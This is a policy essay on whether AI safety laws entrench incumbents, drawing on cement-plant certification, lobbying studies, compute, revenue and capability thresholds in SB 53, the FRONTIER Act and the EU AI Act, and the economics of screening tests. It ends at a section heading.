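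Ryan found that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. There were 15 entries in the years before 1990 and four after. In a simulated market with two incumbents and room for two more companies, the higher entry cost cut the time the market had four competitors by about 40% and raised an incumbent's profit by about 6%. He estimated the total loss to cement buyers and producers at $810 million to $3.2 billion.

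Exits fell too, from 51 before 1990 to six afterwards. An incumbent that expects fewer challengers has less reason to leave, so the drop in exits doesn't show that the amendments were good for competition. Counting only failed start-ups could be similarly misleading in a study of AI, because the count would leave out companies that were never founded.

Ryan's figures depend on comparing two decades, so anything else that discouraged new plants in the 1990s could inflate them. Industry sources expected certification to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant, far less than the $41 million he estimated. Delay and legal uncertainty may account for some of the difference. His estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $2 million to $85 million, which includes the industry's figure.

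The study is most useful as a warning about ordinary cost analysis. Ryan found that incumbents gained from the amendments because fewer competitors entered the market. An official who only added up each company's compliance spending would have missed this effect and counted the incumbents as losers.

Under the cement rule, a company certified a new plant once and could then run it for many years. AI developers replace their models much more often, so if every new model needed a licence, incumbents would have to keep applying, unless the law exempted models based on ones they already had a licence for.

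### Companies that ask for regulation

Large companies are more likely than small ones to support regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, sorted more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the company wanted stricter or looser rules. They classified a sample by hand and trained an AI system to do the rest, with an accuracy of 86–87%. Searching for the word "support" would have misled them, because a company may support a resolution to overturn a rule.

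Macedoni and Weinberger found that companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than companies at the 25th, after controlling for differences in capital. The pattern also held when they measured size by employment or market share, and it was strongest in concentrated industries.

Macedoni and Weinberger's explanation, in a 2024 draft, resembles Salop and Scheffman's: a rule that raises fixed costs drives out the weakest companies, and a large survivor can gain more from winning their customers than it pays to comply. In the draft's model, a rule that raises only the cost of each unit sold has no such effect, and neither large nor small companies lobby for it. The draft's main example is tobacco. Philip Morris, the market leader, backed federal regulation of cigarettes in 2009, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it.

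A large company might have other reasons to support a rule. It might want to influence the wording, advertise the quality of its products or protect its reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger tested for all of these, and the link between a company's size and its support remained. Their evidence on the effects of regulation is weaker. Industries with increasing regulation lose more small businesses, and heavily regulated ones tend to become more concentrated, but Macedoni and Weinberger acknowledge that this does not prove cause and effect. Legislators may, for example, focus more on an industry once a few companies dominate it.

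Support for regulation is also too common to reveal much about a particular company. About two-thirds of the lobbying reports with a clear position were in favour, according to *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, klementoninvesting's newsletter article about the study. Suppose that 72% of companies that would gain from weaker competition support a certain rule, and 60% of other companies do too. If you thought a company had a 50% chance of gaining, learning that it supported the rule should raise your estimate to only about 55%.

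Industry opposition is no more reliable a guide to who benefits from a rule. Ryan found that existing cement producers gained from the Clean Air Act amendments, yet he notes that the Portland Cement Association mounted legal opposition to them. These facts may be consistent, because emission limits would have raised the producers' own running costs, whereas the certification of new plants mostly burdened others.

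Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of what the law does to competition. But the study gives a reason to expect such endorsements from AI companies. In the study, companies with heavy debts and specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation, while those that could adapt easily tended to support it. AI labs spend enormous sums on data centres, but they can use the same chips whatever a safety law requires, so they can probably adapt easily too.

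### Entry into frontier AI

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and frontier AI has so few companies that even a large effect on entry would be hard to see. Suppose four new companies a year would normally train a model above the law's compute threshold. If they arrive at random, there is a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in a given year even if nothing has changed. Over five years, the chance of seeing half the expected number or fewer drops to about 1%. Janßen and colleagues could detect a change within a few quarters because developers had been launching 200,000 apps a quarter.

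This year would be a poor test because the Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's models could also have reduced funding or releases, as could preparations for the New York and Illinois laws.

California could start collecting better evidence now. It could count each company's first transparency report as a market entry, since developers below the revenue threshold have to publish these reports too. It could also record when the company finished training the model and how much money it had raised. Longer delays between training and the report, or smaller investments, might show up years before a change in the number of entrants.

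In the meantime, safety duties can be compared with the other things that keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve everyone more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce. Companies that launch early have an advantage, but they have to keep spending on marketing and distribution to keep it. Google and Microsoft had already put such models into their existing products.

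Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer each spend $1 billion on training, and the incumbent has 100 million customers while the newcomer has 5 million. Training costs the incumbent $10 per customer and the newcomer $200. A safety duty that costs each company $20 million would add 20 cents per customer for the incumbent and $4 for the newcomer. The duty would put the newcomer at a disadvantage of $3.80 per customer, compared with $190 from training, which is 50 times as large.

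Data may widen the gap further. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026), an essay without new measurements, argues that AI systems often improve with use and feedback, which would help the company that already has the most users.

New companies have also relied on established ones for money. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies that had invested in five leading labs, including Microsoft in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Nvidia in the other three. Repealing every safety duty would leave that dependence in place.

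These obstacles did not stop xAI. Vipra and Korinek did not list it among the leading labs, yet its Grok 3 was the first model known to cross the state laws' compute threshold. But Elon Musk founded xAI, and few entrants can raise money the way he can.

Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among models behind the frontier, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta had released one, Llama 2, free for commercial use in July 2023. A start-up that adapts such a model avoids most of the cost of training one. Open-weight models also limit what the leading companies can charge, because customers can switch to one that is nearly as good if the price is too high. At the time, the best open-weight models generally lagged behind the leading commercial models.

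A judge assessing an entrenchment claim should therefore ask both how many frontier labs exist and how far the free alternatives lag behind them. For the same reason, a duty that led companies to stop releasing model weights might help incumbents more than one that added a few million dollars to a competing lab's costs.

Vipra and Korinek warn that more competition at the frontier may push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety research. A rule that deterred one entrant might reduce that pressure, although competition among the remaining companies could sustain it.

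### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI is closer to cement than to apps in how few companies compete. The median American cement market had four companies, so each missing entrant mattered to buyers. Developers were still launching about 100,000 apps a quarter after app entry halved. If a sixth AI developer joined five others, all with equal market shares, the HHI would fall from 2,000 to about 1,670. A rule that kept out only that company would still do noticeable harm.

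Whether a duty would deter that company depends on how much it adds to the cost of entry. A 22% increase, as in cement, would be $220 million for a lab with a $1 billion budget, eleven times the $20 million duty in the earlier example. For a lab with a $100 million budget, however, the same $20 million duty would be a 20% increase, close to the one in cement. The comparison is rough, because a cement company paid for certification once and a developer would pay for the duty every year.

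The case of the smaller lab will matter more as computing gets cheaper, especially if audit costs fall more slowly. The revenue threshold in the state laws would spare such a lab the most expensive duties, but a law based on compute alone would burden it much like the rules that coincided with the drop in new entrants to the cement industry.

Foreign competition should also weaken an AI incumbent's position more than it did a cement producer's. Shipping cement more than 500 miles cost about $26 a ton, over a third of its price in most years, so producers competed mainly with others nearby. Even so, American cement imports nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998, as domestic plants approached full capacity and companies imported cement instead of building more plants. An AI company can serve customers on another continent at almost no extra cost. If a safety duty deterred an American start-up,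 a Chinese or European developer might compete in its place.

That would protect customers from high prices, but the law would fail its purpose if foreign models escaped the duty. The GDPR avoids this by covering foreign companies and basing its maximum fines on worldwide revenue. But Johnson and colleagues found that websites with only a small share of EU visitors dropped more suppliers than websites with a large share. They suspect the fines were the reason, since a site with few European visitors still risked a percentage of everything it earned. A foreign AI developer in that position might stop serving the state or country that passed the law, leaving customers there with fewer suppliers. Basing fines on local sales would give developers less reason to leave, but it would also weaken the deterrent for those that earn most of their money elsewhere.

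## Setting thresholds by compute, revenue or spending

The certification rule for American cement applied to every new plant, whoever owned it. An AI law can spare small companies by imposing its duties only on companies above a certain size, measured by training compute, revenue or spending. These numbers become available at different times, and companies can keep each one low in different ways.

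### How to measure size

A developer can estimate a standard language model's training compute from its design by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The developer can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Reaching 10^26 in six months would take about 20,000 of these chips, or 50,000 if they ran at 40% of full speed.

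Companies plan expensive training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much computing a run will use before it starts. A law can therefore require protection against theft before the model is finished. A cloud provider can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total at the time and rechecking the figure after every adjustment would be burdensome. But the EU AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, and the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training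 and 2 × 10^25 afterwards would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts both stages.

How a law counts compute from the later stages of training matters more than it did in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports estimates that these stages had grown to 10–20% of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or a model's learning after release. A legislature can answer these questions, but if states answer them differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

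Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep accounts, but it lags behind a company's growth. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab that launches its first product in January 2027 and takes in $2 billion that year would keep its exemption from the most expensive duties until 2028. If a law counts only income from AI, companies can also dispute which income qualifies. A search company that adds AI answers to its results could say that nearly all of its advertising income comes from ordinary search.

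A lab spends money long before it has customers, so a spending threshold can identify it earlier than a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A developer could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for example through the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies spend this much that an attempt would be conspicuous. Other disputes seem more likely to need attention in drafting, such as whether free computing from an investor counts as spending.

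### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The bill introduced in the U.S. House uses all of these measures. Each tier in the table adds to the duties of the tier above it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report when releasing a model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
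| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from internal use; yearly registration and fee |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

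Revenue and spending include those of affiliates, and the 36-month window moves forward every month. At that rate of sales, the lab that launched in January 2027 would pass $50 million in revenue in about nine days. If it had already spent $1 billion, it would qualify as a large developer on 1 February. Under SB 53, its revenue would not count for another eleven months.

The large tier covers smaller companies than the state laws do. It would include a lab with $20 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in yearly development spending. A duty costing $20 million, as in the earlier example, would equal all of that lab's revenue but only 5% of its development spending.

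The spending test also includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a lab spending close to $1 billion could enter the large tier by hiring more safety testers. The effect is probably small, but a drafter could remove it by excluding those costs.

The provision on updates is a more serious problem. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Yet the bill tells the same official to set the thresholds where they best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

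The restriction has a reasonable motive, since it stops an agency from extending expensive duties to small companies without a vote in Congress. But the revenue and spending tests would protect those companies from the most expensive duties even if the compute threshold fell. Congress could let the official lower only the compute threshold. That would bring more developers into the bottom tier, and most small ones would stay there.

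None of this is law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. The obligations in the July text depend on compute and money, although Saxena described them as depending on what a system can do. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Rep. Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without its sponsor, Obernolte. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the tiers.

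Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats take control of the responsible committee in January and that Rep. Frank Pallone is in line to chair it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends that month, someone will have to reintroduce it, and the new version could have different numbers.

### Anthropic's scope rule

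Anthropic's June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a different combination. Its rule would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and the proposal does not limit the agency to raising them.

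If *C* is training compute, *R* yearly AI revenue and *S* yearly research spending, the rule covers a developer when:

*C* > 10^25 and (*R* > $500 million or *S* > $1 billion)

The FRONTIER Act's large tier replaces the "or" with "and". Using *R*₃ and *S*₃ for totals over 36 months, and counting all revenue, its test is:

*C* > 10^26 and *R*₃ > $50 million and *S*₃ ≥ $1 billion

Anthropic and its main competitors would be subject to Anthropic's own rule, while most small companies would be exempt. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents support regulation to burden small rivals. It fits better with the narrower suspicion that they want to burden well-funded new ones. A new lab with a billion-dollar budget and no product may be the kind of rival that worries Anthropic most, and the rule would cover it because a company can qualify by spending alone. The spending criterion also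 has an obvious safety rationale, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

### Five invented developers

To see the differences, suppose these five developers all offer their models in California and the EU, some of them for free.

- A is an incumbent with $60 billion in yearly revenue. It has trained a 10^27 FLOP model and spends well over $10 billion every three years.
- B is a new lab with no revenue. It spends $1.5 billion a year and has trained a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model.
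- C is a small lab whose 5 × 10^24 FLOP model, distilled from a larger one, can give dangerous help with a biological weapon.
- D is a company with $200 billion in revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending. It has never trained a frontier model from scratch, but it uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune another company's open-weight model, which took 2 × 10^26.
- E is a foreign lab with $300 million in revenue and $400 million in yearly AI spending. It has released the weights of an 8 × 10^25 FLOP model.

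| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All duties | Covered | Very large tier | Covered |
| B | Lighter duties | Covered | Bottom tier | Covered |
| C | Not covered | Only if the AI Office designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| D | Not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| E | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

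B passes $1 billion in spending after eight months. Anthropic's rule covers it from then on, because spending alone is enough. The FRONTIER Act's large tier also requires revenue, so B stays out of that tier however much it spends. Under the Act, B would have to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report when it released a model, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or regular reports on how it uses its models internally.

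A thief can steal the weights of a model that has no customers, and a lab can lose control of a model it uses only for its own research. These risks weaken the easiest defense of the revenue condition, which is that a lab without customers can do little harm. Exempting B would also do little for competition, since the illustrative $20 million duty would cost it 1.3% of its yearly budget. On balance, the "or" rule looks better for a lab of that size.

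C is the hard case for every size-based threshold. In the EU, the AI Office could designate its model, but would first have to find out about it. Counting the compute behind the synthetic data might not help. If a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters wrote 1 trillion tokens of training text for C, that would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 7 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold. A capability-based threshold could cover C if somebody tested the model.

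D shows that a wealthy developer isn't necessarily covered. SB 53's threshold is based on the compute that a developer itself has used, and D has used very little. In the EU, Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and D uses 0.5%. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later modifications when measuring a model, but it's unclear whether a company that did only the last step has "trained" the result. If it has, D would be in the large tier. Anthropic's proposal is also unclear about whether fine-tuning counts as developing a model.

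E is in scope only in the EU, where the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. If E's next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the FRONTIER Act would put E in the large tier, because E has $900 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years. Anthropic's rule would still not cover it. The FRONTIER Act would therefore be stricter on a mid-sized lab than Anthropic's proposal, but more lenient on a rich lab with no sales.

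### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that at first takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26/*g*^*t* FLOP *t* years later.

| Years later | Threefold yearly improvement | Sixfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
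| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years of threefold improvement, an equally capable model would be just above the EU's threshold and far below the American one. With sixfold improvement, it would be below both. A lab with C's resources could then train such a model from scratch, without distillation. At the 2024 prices in Heim and Koessler's paper, 5 × 10^24 operations would cost about $3.5 million.

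Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Their margin of error was five to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Their estimate covers only pre-training, and Heim and Koessler cite evidence that improvements from later stages can be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute. Sixfold is therefore a pessimistic but reasonable assumption.

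A regulator does not have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler point out that the risk from a given capability can fall if defences improve, for example when companies use AI to fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. The risk can also rise if more people want to misuse the models.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because the computing that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for the chips used in machine learning. Epoch AI, in *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025), projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from about ten by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. CSIS counted only three in May 2026. Developers may have trained fewer than Epoch expected, or they may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to count them.

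If the projection for 2030 is roughly right, regulators will be reading reports on 200 models, many of them no longer remarkable, while models below the threshold with the same dangerous capabilities go unexamined. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports but leave more dangerous models unexamined, and lowering it would do the reverse. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and suggest that updates to the threshold will depend on what regulators learn about the risks.

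Their paper also considers a threshold that moves automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute of the largest model. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But somebody would have to know how much compute the largest model used, which its developer may not reveal, and a company could gain or lose duties because of a rival's training run. The threshold would also rise with the leading models, even if older capabilities remained dangerous.

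Another option is to set a lower threshold for a particular field. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialised biology models use roughly a hundredth of the compute of general ones, so many academic groups could have to comply, and data quality seems to affect these models' capabilities more than compute does.

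### Companies that stay just below

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay under it, and there is good evidence from other fields that some do. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, and finds that firms cluster just below that size, with far fewer just above it. Using data from 1995 to 2007 and a model of how managers choose the size of their firms, it estimates that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. It puts the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimated losses depend on the model much more than the finding about clustering does.

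Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened American accounting rules in 2002. Regulators repeatedly postponed its expensive internal-control requirements for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Compared with similar companies, those with a reason to remain small invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. Holding down their share price could save them the cost of the new controls.

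AI companies probably have less reason to hold down revenue. In the earlier example, crossing $500 million costs a company $20 million a year. A lab that expects to double its sales would have to turn away $500 million of business to avoid that cost. A slow-growing company with $490 million in revenue would have a stronger incentive, and its position is closer to that of a French firm with 49 employees.

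Compute is easier to adjust. Large cuts in training compute make a model less capable, which is why Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is difficult to circumvent. But cutting a training run from 1.01 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 operations would hardly change the model, and it would exempt a company with more than $500 million in revenue and no earlier model above the threshold from every duty in SB 53. The company could then improve the model by giving it more time to reason when it answers questions, which uses no training compute.

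CSIS estimated that about fifteen models lay between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but outside estimates are too rough to show whether any of them stopped just short of 10^26. A legislature could require developers to report compute confidentially for models at or above, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It could also phase in the duties over a range of compute, so that one extra operation would not cost a developer $20 million.

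Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its size, with a good chance of getting caught.

### Why size is still a useful filter

Regulators need a way to decide which models to examine before anyone has tested them. Heim and Koessler defend using compute only for this initial selection. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Each step is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use it to decide who must notify the government and test for danger, and let the test results determine most of the safeguards. A developer whose model proved harmless could then drop precautions it had taken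 while waiting for the results.

Other regulators also use simple thresholds to decide when a closer assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although platforms just below that threshold can also cause harm.

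A size threshold also spares most entrants the cost of testing. Without one, Transformer points out, a law would require dangerous-capability tests on every new model, which would mean thousands of tests, mostly on models that obviously posed no such risk. A threshold that rises with the frontier leaves the expense to a handful of companies. This gives critics who dislike safety duties because they protect incumbents a good reason to prefer size-based thresholds.

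Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and focus regulation on the company rather than the model. Some of the risks they see do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a hostile government build powerful models of its own, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also combine a capable AI agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a great deal, creating a danger that testing either model alone could miss.

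They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers change their systems constantly and need to keep monitoring them after release.

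This approach also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. A law could require a covered company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. The company would report a big change between those dates whether it called the change a new model, an update or a new product. The law would also need fewer revisions, because the list of companies that can spend $1 billion a year on AI research changes more slowly than the techniques they use.

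Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach might cover too little. If many small developers could build models that helped with biological weapons, supervising the biggest companies would not be enough. They offer no good answer for models behind the frontier beyond strengthening society's defences, but they suggest that a second set of company rules could work if the number of firms with the dangerous capability were manageable.

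### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. Small models often outperform larger ones. For example, she noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model 22 times its size released seven months earlier.

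That comparison overstates the problem for compute thresholds, because Meta trained its small model on much more text. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, roughly a fivefold difference. A threshold set between those two figures would still cover the worse model and exempt the better one.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. A filter can be useful even if it makes mistakes, as long as a better test follows. This answers her examples well, neither of which came near 10^25. The EU's system largely fits this reasoning, because a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The reasoning is a weaker defence of SB 53, because a developer above both of that law's thresholds has to keep publishing and following a framework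 even if its model proves harmless in every test.

Events since then have supported Hooker more than Heim and Koessler, who expected any weakening of the link between training compute and capability to be gradual and doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model skip generations. Within months OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini's training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. Transformer suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps even for answering questions, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The last option, which versions of SB 1047 included, goes beyond measuring size.

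Hooker is therefore more persuasive about how long a number written into a statute will remain useful, and about models like C's. Heim and Koessler are more persuasive about using compute to decide which models to examine first, because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Hooker's recommendations still use compute, with thresholds that move over time and an index that combines it with other signs of risk. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds can only move upwards, which would help with the growing number of harmless models above the threshold but would not bring in dangerous models below it.

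## Setting thresholds by dangerous capability

Developer C's small model can give dangerous help with a biological weapon, yet no American size-based rule covers it. A capability-based threshold would cover it, but is harder to draft than one based on a number of operations. A legislature has to specify the ability, choose a way to detect it, and decide what a developer must do when a test finds it.

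### Naming the harm and the capability

The drafter should start by naming specific harms, since nobody can test a model for being "dangerous" in general. Anthropic's June framework lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of those worse. Each risk needs its own tests and experts, so a short list keeps the rule cheaper.

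The next step is to define the capability as the help a model gives beyond what people can get without it. Suppose 1% of people with basic laboratory training could complete a dangerous procedure using the internet, and 3% could do it with the model as well. The model has tripled their chances, which means about 20 more successes if 1,000 people try, but probably none if only ten do.

The law also needs a fixed date for the comparison. If it compares each new model with those already on sale, the risk can rise gradually. Five releases in a row could each raise the success rate by 2 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 11%, without any of them crossing a 5-point threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

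A clause might read:

> A model has a covered biological capability if, with its safeguards turned off, it makes a person with basic laboratory training at least twice as likely to produce a listed pathogen as that person would be with the tools publicly available on 1 January 2023.

The wording on safeguards matters because developers can sell one model in several forms. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. A thief who stole the weights could remove any safeguards that run as separate software, so the law should require the underlying model to be measured before its protections are assessed.

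A legislature could instead limit the risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry group, explains why this is difficult for AI, which has little accident history and may fail in new ways. The Forum treats capability thresholds as a compromise because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is.

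### Capability levels already in use

AI companies have used capability levels for years, and the EU AI Act has a legal definition that sounds similar. The entries below for OpenAI come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and those for Anthropic come from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Level | What a model must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Company policy |
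| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets from a general goal | Company policy |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Company policy |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help expert teams to make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Company policy |
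| EU, "high-impact capabilities" | Match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models | Law |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

These company levels have some legal force in California, where SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. The developer can still change a level, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

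The EU definition is legally binding, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A model could qualify by being excellent at mathematics and translation. Another could stop qualifying as the leading models improve, even though it can still help someone make a weapon. To designate C's model, the AI Office would have to argue that a small, specialised system is equivalent to the most advanced ones in capability or impact. Under the EU's code of practice, developers define levels of risk by what their models can do. This is closer to a dangerous-capability threshold, but signing the code is voluntary.

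### A cheap test first

A full test for dangerous capabilities can take specialists weeks, so a law should first require a cheap automated screening test. Suppose developers release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the screening test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the others.

| Screening result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
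| Flagged for a full test | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Cleared | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

About two-thirds of the full tests go to harmless models, because the screening test wrongly flags some of them and they outnumber dangerous models 19 to 1.

Screening models first still saves a lot of money. If screening costs $10,000 per model and a full test costs $2 million (both invented figures), the total is $58 million, compared with $400 million for giving all 200 models the full test.

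The missed model is more troubling. A regulator could make the screening test harder to pass. If the stricter version caught all 10 dangerous models but flagged 30% of the harmless ones, 67 models would need full tests instead of 28. The extra 39 tests would cost $78 million, which might be worth paying if the missed model could help start an epidemic. Spot checks that fully tested a random tenth of the cleared models would cost about $34 million and have only a 10% chance of finding the dangerous one. It would probably be more useful to let outside researchers and company employees submit evidence about a cleared model, and to let the regulator order a full test in response.

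### Who should pay for the tests

In the example, the developers of harmless models would pay $38 million for full tests that find nothing. A $2 million test is trivial for A, which has $60 billion in revenue. C could have trained its model for about $3.5 million at 2024 prices, so the test would add more than half to that cost.

A fair arrangement would have the developer pay for the screening test and the public pay for any full test that finds the model harmless. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous could skip the full test and accept the duties.

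The money could come from taxes or from a levy on AI revenue. If the companies paying the levy had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a rate of 0.06% would cover all the testing in the example. Entrants with little revenue would pay almost nothing. Anthropic's framework also supports government or pooled funding, mainly so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they examine. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

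Public funding helps an entrant only if the public tester can do the work promptly. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has enough expertise or money. Some of those insiders may want to do the testing themselves, but *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) notes that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

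A free test with a long queue could cost an entrant more than a paid one. A 30-day wait could waste up to $123 million of developer B's spending. B would therefore care far more about the test's speed than its price, while C would care about both. A law could set a deadline for results and let developers submit a nearly finished model, so that most testing happens before training ends.

### What a full test can establish

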